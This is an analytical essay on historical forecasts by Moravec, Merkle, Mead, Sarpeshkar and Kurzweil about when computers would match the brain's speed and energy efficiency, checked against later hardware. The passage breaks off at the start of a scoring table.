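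Moravec's ten-year forecast was about price. He estimated that in 1976 $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a KA-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. He expected the cost of computing to fall 100-fold in five years, as manufacturers put processors into stoves, televisions and cars, and then tenfold in the next five. A million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million such machines, enough to put "human equivalence within reach".

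John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, was sceptical. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that with current ideas even a billion times more processing power might not produce human-level intelligence, and that good enough programs might achieve it on existing computers. But he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. He also pointed out that, by Moravec's estimates, a KA-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, so if brute force could solve vision, Moravec could demonstrate it slowly on existing hardware.

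The hardware forecast can be checked without settling that argument. A million KA-10s would execute about 10¹² instructions per second. In July 1988, Taber's *Von Neumann's Souped-Up Supercomputer* described the fastest computer then working, an ETA10 in New Jersey, which performed 3×10⁹ operations per second. *The History of the Development of Parallel Computing* lists a similar speed, 2.1×10⁹, for that year's Cray Y-MP. Twelve years after the essay, the fastest machine at any price was still about 300 times too slow.

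The price was also far off. *A Remade I.B.M. Reinvents the Mainframe*, a 1993 press report, put a new 64-processor IBM machine at about $2.7 million for a peak of 8×10⁹ FLOP per second, or 3×10⁹ per million dollars. A computer first reached 10¹² FLOP per second in December 1996, according to Time's *computing reaches record speed*. Intel built it for the US Department of Energy for about $55 million. These comparisons are somewhat harsh because a FLOP is more work than a KA-10 instruction, but the difference is not a factor of hundreds.

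Much of the error came from the 100-fold fall in price that Moravec expected in the first five years. His price history showed a steady tenfold fall every five years, and at that rate a thousandfold fall takes 15 years, not ten. His starting point was probably too optimistic as well. A thousand small computers, each running almost a million instructions per second, would already have had a third of the speed that IBM offered per million dollars in 1993. He was pricing separate processors and memory rather than a finished machine that could work on one problem.

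AI researchers saw even less of the improvement than these figures suggest. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, describes a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990, when the computing power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Laboratories had used the gains to get cheaper computers and more of them.

The components Moravec favoured didn't lead to brain-like efficiency either. Manufacturers used injection logic in some watches and microprocessors, then largely abandoned it as C-MOS chips became faster and denser. In 1983 IBM ended its project to build a Josephson computer, after trouble with the memory chips and steady improvement in silicon. Moravec had rated C-MOS only twice as efficient as TTL, but it became the basis of nearly all later computers.

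His figures also imply an energy target. A million KA-10s running on a total of 40 watts would execute 2.5×10¹⁰ instructions per joule. NVIDIA's Titan X had reached that rate in 32-bit arithmetic by 2016, forty years after the essay, and the leading supercomputer of late 2026 achieves almost three times that rate in 64-bit arithmetic. His unrounded ratio of 4.7 million machines raises the target to 1.2×10¹¹, which the supercomputer does not reach but NVIDIA's H100 passed in 2022 in 16-bit arithmetic.

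### Merkle's energy per impulse

In 1989, Merkle instead used the electrical properties of the nerve fibre to calculate the energy that an impulse uses per millimetre.

An impulse discharges the fibre's membrane, which the cell must then recharge, so Merkle treated each stretch of fibre as a capacitor. He assumed that a small gap in the insulation exposes 30 square microns of membrane. At the usual one microfarad per square centimetre, this exposed membrane has a capacitance of 3×10⁻¹³ farads. The insulated stretch next to it is 500 times as long but has 1/250 of the capacitance per unit of area, so it adds twice as much capacitance, for a total of 9×10⁻¹³ farads. The voltage is 0.11 volts, the sum of 0.06 across the resting membrane and the equivalent of 0.05 from the difference in sodium concentration.

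**energy = ½ × C × V² = ½ × (9×10⁻¹³) × 0.11² ≈ 5×10⁻¹⁵ joules**

The energy a transistor uses also depends on capacitance times voltage squared (C × V²), so the fibre's low voltage gives it an advantage. A circuit with the same capacitance running at one volt would use more than 80 times as much energy.

At 10 watts, this energy gives his limit of 2×10¹⁵ impulse-millimetres per second. To convert this limit into synaptic operations, he reasoned that people can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to cross at most 100 synapses. He guessed that the signal travels about 100 millimetres in that time, which gives one synapse per millimetre.

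To get the efficiency, divide the operations per second by the same 10 watts:

**efficiency = (power ÷ energy per impulse) ÷ power = 1 ÷ energy per impulse = 2×10¹⁴ operations per joule**

Because the power cancels out, Merkle's efficiency figure depends only on the energy per impulse, the distance between synapses, and the decision to leave out the rest of the brain's power.

Merkle's figure for the energy per impulse is probably too low. He deliberately chose a small gap, and he noted that larger fibres, uninsulated fibres and other uses of energy would all raise the figure. He thought his limit was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. If impulses use ten times as much energy, the brain performs 2×10¹³ operations per joule, and the leading chips of late 2026 already reach half of that at their 4-bit peak.

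Merkle's figure for the brain's efficiency is 200 times Moravec's 10¹² bits per joule, although both started from the brain's power and basic facts about neurons. Moravec counted one event per neuron per millisecond, while Merkle counted every millimetre that an impulse travels. If hardware efficiency doubles every two years, this difference in counting alone makes Merkle's parity date about 15 years later than Moravec's.

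The choice also changes how close the brain seems to the physical limit. By Moravec's count, it uses 350 million times the minimum energy per bit, while Merkle's impulse uses about 1.7 million times the minimum per millimetre. People still argue about how close the brain is. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies to Cannell, who had attacked the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for saying the brain uses about a million times the minimum energy. Cannell objected that a synapse does something like an analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a binary switch. The answer affects how far computers could eventually surpass the brain's efficiency, but not when they match it.

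### TF-1 and Merkle's "soon"

Merkle wrote that engineers would "soon" build hardware that could perform more operations per second than the brain, however much power the hardware used, but he didn't forecast when computers would match the brain's energy efficiency. His example of such hardware was TF-1, which IBM was building at Yorktown Heights, New York. It was to perform 10¹² FLOP per second, and he expected it to be working in 1991.

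That speed was a tenth of the lowest value in his own range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁶. He may have been thinking of his retina-based estimate of 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions per second, since he had just discussed additions. But TF-1 would have reached only the bottom of that range.

*The Switching Network of the TF-1 Parallel Supercomputer* (Denneau, Hochschild and Schichman, 1988) described the part that would connect the machine's processors. According to Time's *Fast and Smart*, the plans called for 33,000 processors, 4,000 miles of internal wiring and a switch 80 feet across. Merkle had observed that getting a signal from one gate to another becomes a major problem as gates become faster and smaller.

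IBM appears never to have finished TF-1. In December 1991, the year it was due, the company gave another group twelve months to ship a parallel computer, according to an O'Reilly history of the product. That group adapted standard workstations and a switch from Yorktown, and released the SP1 in September 1993. Tech Monitor (1992) reported that IBM now expected a research project called Vulcan to reach 10¹² FLOP per second by 1995. Denneau and Hochschild, who co-wrote *Architecture and implementation of Vulcan* (Tsao, Nathanson and colleagues, 2002), worked on Vulcan too. A machine that IBM's research centre installed in 1993 had a peak speed of 1.6×10¹⁰ FLOP per second, according to TOP500, less than a fiftieth of TF-1's planned speed.

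Intel's machine reached 10¹² FLOP per second in December 1996, more than tripling the previous record, held by Hitachi. So the speed Merkle expected in 1991 arrived more than five years late. The completed machine had 9,072 processors and a top speed of 1.8×10¹² FLOP per second, according to Sandia's *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*.

Supercomputers took longer to reach the higher values in Merkle's range. Bell's *Supercomputers The Amazing Race* (2015) dates the first machine above 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to 2008 and lists one with 1.76×10¹⁶ in 2012. Supercomputers therefore passed Merkle's highest estimate within 23 years. His "soon" was a fair description if the brain performs 10¹² operations per second, but not if it performs 10¹⁶.

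Computers still haven't reached his figure for efficiency. In late 2026, leading chips peak at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule in 4-bit arithmetic, a twentieth of the 2×10¹⁴ that his energy per impulse implies.

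## Carver Mead's forecast that digital chips would stay far behind, 1990 to 1998

Unlike Moravec, Carver Mead argued in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) that digital chips would never come close to the brain's energy efficiency. Mead, an engineer at Caltech, had co-written the standard book on packing large circuits onto a chip. He estimated that even the best possible digital chips would be ten million times less energy-efficient than the brain, and he gave no date for parity.

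### The arithmetic behind the limit

Mead measured efficiency in joules per operation, the inverse of operations per joule, so lower is better. A typical microprocessor of 1990 performed about 10 million operations per second on one watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. A whole computer, with its circuit boards, power supply and fans, used about 10⁻⁵ joules per operation.

The smallest transistors then measured about one micron, a thousandth of a millimetre. Mead expected engineers to shrink them tenfold within ten years and then reach a physical limit, below which devices would stop working. Transistors a tenth as wide can be packed 100 times as densely, and he assumed efficiency would rise by about the same factor. That gives 10⁻⁹ joules per operation for the best possible digital chip. He expected a whole computer to use 100 to 1,000 times that much energy per operation.

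A hundredfold gain was a reasonable guess. The energy a transistor uses depends on capacitance times the square of voltage, so a tenfold fall in capacitance and a threefold fall in voltage would cut it 90-fold.

Mead estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second. He multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by ten nerve pulses per second, as Merkle had done a year earlier. He put the brain's power consumption at "a few watts" and the energy of each operation at 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

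| | Joules per operation | Multiple of the brain's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |
| Microprocessor, 1990 | 10⁻⁷ | 1 billion |
| Whole computer, 1990 | 10⁻⁵ | 100 billion |
| Best possible digital chip | 10⁻⁹ | 10 million |
| Best possible whole digital computer | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 billion |

Mead concluded that even at the limit, a digital system would need 10 megawatts to process information as fast as one brain. That figure covers only the chips (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷ watts). By his estimate of the overhead, the whole machine would need 1 to 10 gigawatts.

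Mead's value for the brain is the weakest part of his calculation. At 10⁻¹⁶ joules each, 10¹⁶ operations per second would use one watt rather than a few watts, and the brain uses about 20. At 20 watts, each operation would take 2×10⁻¹⁵ joules, and the best possible chip would be 500,000 times less efficient than the brain, rather than ten million times. Merkle's figure of 5×10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre of nerve fibre also suggests that Mead's value was too low, since it is 50 times what Mead allowed for a whole synaptic operation.

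### Where the energy goes

Like Moravec, Mead thought the basic components of computers were already fairly efficient. Switching one of the smallest transistors took about 10⁻¹³ joules in 1990, and he expected that to fall to 10⁻¹⁵ joules within ten years, which would put it "within shooting range" of the nervous system. But a digital operation took a million times as much energy as switching one transistor, which he attributed to two causes.

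One was wiring, since charging the wire that carries a signal takes about 100 times as much energy as charging the transistor at its end. The other was the number of transistors. A typical operation switched about 10,000 of them, because digital circuits represent every number as ones and zeros and build a multiplication from simple logic gates.

**10⁻¹³ joules × 100 for wiring × 10,000 transistors = 10⁻⁷ joules per operation**

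Mead thought engineers could recover the factor of 100 with either digital or analog circuits by arranging computations so that data travelled shorter distances. Digital chips designed this way had already cut power use by a factor of 10 to 100.

His limit for digital technology counted only the gain from smaller transistors and left out this saving. With the saving included, the best possible digital chip would use between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹⁰ joules per operation, so the gap of ten million was too large even by his own evidence.

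### Analog circuits

To recover the factor of 10,000, Mead proposed to stop using transistors as switches. In an analog circuit, a voltage or current can take any value, so it can represent a number directly. Two currents that flow into the same wire add up without any logic gates, and a capacitor keeps a running total of the current that reaches it. A transistor can also compute an exponential, because over a wide range its current grows exponentially with the voltage on its gate. The currents through a nerve cell's membrane follow a very similar curve. Mead used the word "neuromorphic" for systems that use these effects the way the nervous system does.

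His main example was a silicon retina designed by Misha Mahowald. Resistors connect each light sensor's circuit to six neighbours, and the voltage at each connection settles at a weighted average of the light nearby. The chip outputs the difference between each sensor's reading and its local average, which brings out edges and compensates for overall brightness. To do the same, a digital processor would need a series of multiplications and additions for every point in the image.

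Mead estimated that the retina chip and similar analog chips used 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation. This was 10,000 times less energy than a digital design in the same technology would use, but 100,000 times more than his figure for the brain. The comparison with digital favours the analog chips, because he counted the operations a digital chip would need to do the same job, and the retina chip could do only that job.

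Small differences between transistors also cause errors in analog circuits. Mahowald's retina produced a random pattern under uniform light because no two of its transistors were exactly alike. A later version used ultraviolet light to adjust the electric charge stored in each pixel until the pixels' outputs matched.

Mead thought circuits that could adapt like this would tolerate defects well enough for engineers to use a whole silicon wafer as one system instead of cutting it into chips. He predicted that within one or two decades such a wafer would perform about 10¹³ operations per second and give off a few hundred milliwatts of heat. At 300 milliwatts, that would be 3×10¹³ operations per joule, about three times the 4-bit peak of leading chips in late 2026.

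### Sarpeshkar's comparison of 1998

Rahul Sarpeshkar, a former doctoral student of Mead's, repeated the comparison with a specific processor. In *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), he estimated that the brain performs 3.6×10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second on 12 watts, or 3×10¹⁴ operations per joule.

Sarpeshkar used the DEC Alpha 21164 processor and based its speed on a program that does computations similar to those in the human ear. In 1995, a server with this chip ran the program 1,275 times as fast as an old VAX computer. Sarpeshkar estimated that the VAX would perform 200,000 FLOP per second, so the Alpha would perform 255 million. At 40 watts, that is about 6×10⁶ FLOP per joule, which made the brain about 50 million times as efficient.

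Mead had estimated the same gap at a factor of a billion. The two processors are about equally efficient, at 10⁷ operations per joule for Mead's and 6×10⁶ for the Alpha. Sarpeshkar's gap is smaller because he estimated that the brain performs about a third as many operations and uses 12 times as much power as Mead's figure implies.

Other researchers estimated gaps of similar size in those years. In *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience*, Sejnowski and Churchland (1993) wrote that the bee's brain was seven orders of magnitude more efficient than the most efficient manufactured computer. Sarpeshkar credited Mead as the first scientist to point out the discrepancy, but Moravec's figures from the 1970s had already put the KA-10 about a billion times behind the brain.

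Sarpeshkar disagreed with Mead about the remedy. He argued that the most efficient computer would combine analog and digital methods and spread each piece of information over many wires. An analog signal needs much more power as its precision rises, because it has to stand out more clearly from the noise. Several wires each carrying a rough value can therefore use less power than one wire carrying a precise value.

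The electronic cochlea in the 1997 thesis *Efficient precise computation with noisy components* suggests how far analog chips still had to go. It covered a millionfold range of sound intensity on less than half a milliwatt, while the human cochlea covers a trillionfold range on an estimated few tens of microwatts.

### How digital chips passed the limit

Mead's forecast was about right for the first ten years. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts computers with the Pentium III processor, released in 1999, in the range of nanojoules (10⁻⁹ joules) per operation. But chips kept improving, and the same review puts NVIDIA's P100 and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), both in use by 2016, in the range of picojoules (10⁻¹² joules).

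KAIROS, the most efficient supercomputer of late 2026, uses 1.4×10⁻¹¹ joules per 64-bit FLOP, 73 times better than Mead's limit for a chip. His limit for whole computers is a fairer comparison, because KAIROS's figure includes energy used by more than its processors. KAIROS beats that limit by a factor of at least 7,000.

Mead's limit failed partly because transistors kept working at sizes well below a tenth of a micron. Leugering (2024) reports in *Neuromorphic engineering* that they are now just a few nanometres across, but that they leak a lot of current and will leak more if they shrink further.

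Digital engineers also reduced both kinds of waste that Mead had described. The TPU passes data only between neighbouring circuits, and Google claimed that the chip performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule as other processors of its generation. At lower precision, each operation needs fewer transistors. Multiplying two 64-bit whole numbers takes 4,096 one-bit multiplications, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16.

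So Mead was right about where the energy went, but he greatly underestimated how much of it digital designers could save.

### Was Mead right?

*Our Technology*, an undated page by Stanford's Brains in Silicon group, states that Mead "predicted correctly" how far computers would lag behind the brain's efficiency. According to the page, one instruction on a present-day computer takes ten million times as much energy as one synaptic activation in the brain. The group's leader, Boahen, joined Mead's laboratory in 1990, according to Scientific American's *Neuroelectronics Make Smarter Computer Chips*.

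The Stanford page puts the power of a computer that executes one instruction per synaptic activation at 100 megawatts, while Mead's figure was 10 megawatts. At his rate of 10¹⁶ activations per second, 100 megawatts is 10⁻⁸ joules per instruction, ten times his limit for a chip. The ratio of computer power to brain power is ten million in both cases only because the page also implies a 10-watt brain, ten times the power in Mead's calculation.

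The table shows how the verdict changes with the operation counted.

| Operation | Joules per operation | Compared with Mead's chip limit | Power for 10¹⁶ operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor instruction, as implied by Stanford | 10⁻⁸ | 10 times worse | 100 megawatts |
| Mead's limit for a digital chip | 10⁻⁹ | Equal | 10 megawatts |
| 64-bit FLOP, measured on a whole machine (KAIROS) | 1.4×10⁻¹¹ | 73 times better | 140 kilowatts |
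| 16-bit FLOP, peak of a leading chip | 5×10⁻¹³ | 2,000 times better | 5 kilowatts |
| 4-bit FLOP, peak of a leading chip | 10⁻¹³ | 10,000 times better | 1 kilowatt |

An instruction on a general-purpose computer is the closest match to what Mead counted in 1990, so it is the most favourable test for him. Even by that test, computers have probably passed his limit. Suppose that whole computers started at his 10⁻⁵ joules per operation in 1990 and followed the rates Koomey found, doubling in efficiency every 1.57 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years since. They would have reached about 10⁻⁷ joules in 2000, the better end of Mead's limit for a whole machine, and would be near 10⁻¹⁰ in 2026. This estimate is rough because Koomey's slower rate comes from data that end in 2009.

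Stanford also describes Mead's prediction as an extrapolation of Moore's law, with computer performance doubling every 18 months. Ten years at that rate gives the hundredfold gain he expected. But Mead wrote that the gains would end there unless someone invented a new class of device. His number was a good forecast for 2000, but it was not a permanent limit on digital chips.

Mead compared one synaptic operation with one digital operation. A synapse may do more than a 4-bit multiplication, which would favor his forecast. With his value for the brain, the gap would still be ten million today only if one synaptic operation were worth 73 of KAIROS's 64-bit FLOPs or 10,000 4-bit FLOPs.

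Claims of very large gaps are still common, often because they combine a high estimate of the brain's performance with figures for old hardware. *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) says the best supercomputers are eight orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, using 100 picojoules per multiply-accumulate (one multiplication plus one addition) where the brain uses less than 10⁻¹⁸ joules. But it also says the brain performs 10¹⁸ multiply-accumulates per second on 20 watts, which is 2×10⁻¹⁷ joules each and reduces the gap to a factor of five million. Using KAIROS, at about 27 picojoules per multiply-accumulate (two FLOPs), would reduce it to 1.4 million. NIST, the American standards institute, also estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, which makes Frontier a million times less efficient. With Mead's estimate of 10¹⁶, the factor would be about 10,000.

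New limits for digital chips have the same weakness as Mead's if they don't specify the operation. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* reports a typical estimate of 10⁻¹³ joules per operation as the minimum for today's kind of chip. Leading AI chips already reach that figure at their 4-bit peak, but KAIROS still uses more than a hundred times as much energy per operation in 64-bit arithmetic.

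### Mead's retrospective

Mead reviewed the field in *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022; in print March 2023). He still considered wiring the main problem, and now estimated that general-purpose chips lose a factor of more than 1,000 by moving data around instead of using it where it originates. A signal that leaves the chip takes at least another thousand times as much energy.

Mead called this a "factor-of-1000 opportunity" for algorithms that keep data local. Digital designers could take advantage of it too, and some of their chips had already cut the energy for the same operation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In 1990 he had estimated the whole opportunity at a factor of 100.

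Mead also estimated how much power a chip would need to run a neural network with 10¹² weights, about six times as many as the language model GPT-3. He assumed 4-bit digital arithmetic and a chip that held all the weights and used each one 32 times before fetching it again. Each pass through the network would then use 0.05 joules, so 30 passes per second would take 1.5 watts.

Dividing 0.05 joules by 10¹² gives 5×10⁻¹⁴ joules for each multiplication and addition, which is 20,000 times better than the limit Mead had set for digital chips in 1990. Storing the weights on separate memory chips would take 10 to 100 times as much power, but the result would still be at least about 200 times better than that limit.

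Mead still thought analog circuits could be far more efficient than digital ones. In his design, each weight is a charge stored on a transistor, which multiplies the incoming signal by that weight, and a shared wire adds up the results. Nearly all the power goes to the circuits between the network's layers. There are only 20 million of these circuits, compared with a trillion weights, so he estimated that the chip could use 10,000 times less power than the digital version.

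That would be 5×10⁻¹⁸ joules per multiplication and addition, a twentieth of his 1990 figure for a synaptic operation. It is hard to know how much of this saving a working chip would keep. Mead noted that engineers had tried the approach only at small scale. Analog signals pick up noise at every step, so the chip would have to restore them every few layers. Transistors also differ more from one another as they shrink, and a technician would have to set each weight by repeatedly measuring and correcting it.

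Analog chips have had a large advantage on paper since 1990, but few have become commercial products. Leugering gives several reasons. Engineers designed analog circuits largely by hand, while software increasingly generated digital ones, and customers could wait two years for a digital computer that was twice as efficient. Neural networks were also out of favour in the 1990s, so there was little money in hardware for them.

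Even a very efficient analog chip may save little energy in a small device, where the sensor, the radio link or a status light can use more power than the computing. Leugering suggests building larger neuromorphic chips that draw tens of watts, as the brain does, though they would have to compete with GPUs.

Mead had expected analog circuits, rather than digital ones, to use whole wafers. In 1990 he wrote that attempts to build digital systems on whole wafers had failed because of defects and heat. But the wafer-scale system he described in 2022, made by Cerebras, is digital. It works despite its defects and uses water cooling to remove 20 kilowatts of heat.

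## Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates for an affordable brain-scale computer, 1988 to 2024

The best-known forecasts of when a computer would match the brain are based on price. Moravec and Kurzweil each estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then extended a chart of computing per dollar until $1,000 would buy that many. Their dates did not depend on how many watts the machine would draw, but anyone who knows what hardware costs per watt can convert the forecasts into ones about efficiency.

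### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In his 1976 energy calculation, Moravec counted how often neurons and transistors could switch. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started instead with the retina, whose function engineers had learned to imitate. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection.

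**10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS**

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. For a brain running on 20 watts, that is 5×10¹² instructions per joule.

This is 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec thought that was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

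Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth would have been about as plausible.

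The weakest step is scaling from the retina to the brain, which Moravec (2000) called a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. The exact ratio of sizes matters little. Kurzweil later compared the brain with only the image-processing part of the retina and found the brain 75,000 times as heavy. The choice between comparing sizes and comparing numbers of neurons matters more. By Moravec's counts, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would lower his estimate a hundredfold.

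Moravec based his date on how fast computing power for a given price was growing. It had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. At that pace, he expected $1,000 machines to match the brain in the 2020s. Two years later he wrote that the PCs of 1999 were a million times too weak, and that closing the gap would take two or three decades. A millionfold gain is 20 doublings, which takes 20 years at one a year and 30 years at one every 18 months.

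Moravec expected supercomputers to be powerful enough to match the brain within about ten years, and they were. The first machine above 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten times his figure, ran in 2008. But he thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so he based his forecast on when such a machine would cost $1,000.

Moravec mentioned heat only as one of several obstacles that engineers had already overcome. In the mid-1970s, experts had warned that chips would soon produce too much heat to remove. If ordinary components stopped improving, he expected new ones, such as single-electron transistors, to replace them and use much less power.

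### How Moravec's figure and date changed

Moravec (2004) reviewed his own forecasts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Over about 25 years, his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold, while the machine he had in mind changed from a national project to a personal computer.

| When | Operations per second | Basis | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
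| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | Switching in neurons and circuits | Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | Within about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | Same | Supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* (1998) | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

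Moravec later remembered his first forecast as more accurate than it was. He recalled predicting that this much computing would cost a few billion dollars, but in his 1976 essay he had predicted a price of one million.

The forecast from the end of the 1970s did well. It assumed that AI researchers would get the kind of money that weapons laboratories spent on computers. Intel's 1996 supercomputer reached 10¹² FLOP per second slightly earlier than forecast, although it went to a weapons laboratory, not to AI researchers.

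Moravec switched from scaling by neuron count to scaling by volume because most neurons in the brain are much larger than those in the retina. A larger neuron may well do more computing, but volume also includes wiring and supporting tissue. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of Kurzweil's latest book, the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds three quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume. Switching to volume therefore cuts the cerebellum's share of the brain's estimated computing from three quarters to a tenth.

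The 1988 figure of 10¹³ operations doesn't quite fit either method. Moravec's 1998 paper gives the brain 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and multiplying the retina's 10⁹ operations by that ratio gives 10¹². To get 10¹³, he must have multiplied by 10,000.

Between the two books, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the target price tenfold, so the target required a hundred times as much computing per dollar. These revisions delayed his date less than they might have, because computing was getting cheaper faster than he had expected. He still expected computers to reach the target by about 2030.

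### Kurzweil's figures

Kurzweil used the connections between neurons to estimate that the brain performs 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match that speed by 2019.

**10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2×10¹⁶**

He repeated the figure in *The Singularity*, a talk from about 2001, and again expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about twenty years. A connection that took five milliseconds to reset could work at most 200 times per second, so using that rate means counting every connection as constantly busy. With the average of 0.7 impulses per second that Olin-Ammentorp uses, the same formula gives 7×10¹³.

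For his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil collected estimates based on programs that do the work of one part of the brain. Besides Moravec's retina, he used two others:

- Software by Lloyd Watts that locates sounds needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions that do this job contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴.
- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸ calculations per second. Scaled up to 10¹¹ neurons, that is 10¹⁵.

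He then chose 10¹⁶ to be conservative. He thought a copy of a particular person's mind might need 10¹⁹, because simulating each signal at a connection in detail takes about a thousand calculations.

Kurzweil's best-known date for a $1,000 brain-scale computer was about 2020, although his chart put 10¹⁶ calculations per second in a personal computer by 2025. He chose the earlier date because chips designed for one kind of task could be a thousand times cheaper per calculation, and because people could use other computers' idle time over the internet. Borrowing idle time might make a calculation cheaper for the person who needs it, but the borrowed computers still use electricity.

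Kurzweil wrote that if the estimate of the brain's computing power were a thousand times too low, the delay would be only about eight years. That requires ten doublings in eight years, or one about every ten months. Energy efficiency, at one doubling every two years, would take twenty years to make up the same error.

By 2024 Kurzweil had lowered his figure. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* gives 10¹⁴ and adds that machines would "soon" be able to do far more if this proved too little. The new figure matches Moravec's and the bottom of Kurzweil's 2005 range.

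The change matters for judging his record, because by the new figure $1,000 already bought a brain's worth of computing when the book came out. Kurzweil told Science Friday that a dollar now bought 135 billion calculations per second, which is 1.35×10¹⁴ for $1,000. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he gives half a trillion per dollar, almost four times as much. Neither value is quite the price of a computer, because the last two points on the book's chart are for Google's TPUs, which customers can only lease.

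### Kurzweil on power and reversible computing

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil discussed energy separately from his dates. He included a chart of falling watts per MIPS, but warned that the number of MIPS in each device was also growing exponentially. He proposed using many slow processors instead of a few fast ones. A slower processor can run at a lower voltage, so it uses much less power. He pointed out that the brain works this way too, with about 100 trillion connections, each slow and cool.

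He thought that with enough processors working in parallel, operations per joule could rise as fast as MIPS per dollar. This is the closest he came to an efficiency forecast, and it implies that the price of hardware per watt stays the same.

Kurzweil expected that parallel processing would eventually not be enough, and that computers would have to become reversible. An ordinary computer erases its intermediate results, and erasing a bit always releases some heat. A reversible computer would keep them, copy out the answer and then run the program backwards to its starting state. In principle it would use energy only to copy the answer and correct errors. He cited proofs by the physicists Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett that such a machine could do any computation.

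Computers don't need to be reversible to match the brain. At 10¹⁶ operations per second on 20 watts, each operation can use 2×10⁻¹⁵ joules, about 700,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. Kurzweil was thinking of machines far beyond the brain, such as a one-kilogram computer that performs 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat. His chart of computing per dollar showed $1,000 buying that much computing by 2080.

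He also described an experimental computer made of DNA molecules that performed 6.6×10¹⁴ calculations per second on 50 millionths of a watt, or 1.3×10¹⁹ calculations per joule. That is far more than any estimate for the brain, but the computer could not run ordinary programs because all its molecules had to do the same operation at the same time.

### Converting price into efficiency

A price forecast gives operations per second per dollar. To convert it into efficiency, multiply by what the hardware costs per watt:

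**operations per joule = operations per second per dollar × dollars of hardware per watt**

Graphics cards offer consumers the most arithmetic for $1,000. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, on sale in 2019 when Kurzweil's first deadline passed, had a list price of $999 and was rated to draw up to 250 watts. NVIDIA released the RTX 5080 in January 2025 at the same list price, with a rating of 360 watts. The price per watt therefore fell from about $4.00 to $2.80.

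At 16 bits, for example, the older card performs 1.1×10¹⁴ operations per second, or 1.1×10¹¹ per dollar. Multiplying by $4.00 per watt gives 4.3×10¹¹ operations per joule. The table uses NVIDIA's dense peak rates.

| Precision | 2080 Ti, operations per second | 2080 Ti, per joule | 5080, operations per second | 5080, per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1.3×10¹³ | 5.4×10¹⁰ | 5.6×10¹³ | 1.6×10¹¹ |
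| 16 bits | 1.1×10¹⁴ | 4.3×10¹¹ | 2.3×10¹⁴ | 6.3×10¹¹ |
| 8 bits | 2.2×10¹⁴ | 8.6×10¹¹ | 4.5×10¹⁴ | 1.3×10¹² |
| 4 bits | 4.3×10¹⁴ | 1.7×10¹² | 9.0×10¹⁴ | 2.5×10¹² |

These rates make both cards look better than they are in practice. A card needs a computer around it, which adds to the price and the power, and shops often charge more than the list price. The 16-bit rates also assume the cards add up their results at 16 bits. Programmers often prefer to keep the totals at 32 bits, which halves the speed of both cards.

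At 32 bits, the newer card performs 4.2 times as many operations per dollar as the older one, but only 2.9 times as many per joule. At 16 bits, the figures are 2.1 and 1.5 times. Energy efficiency improved less than operations per dollar because the newer card draws 44% more power for the same money. Kurzweil had thought efficiency could keep pace with price.

### The forecasts scored on price

This table compares each target with a card from around the forecast date. "Met" means the card performs at least the forecast number of operations per second.

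| Forecast | Target and deadline | Card | At 32 bits | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
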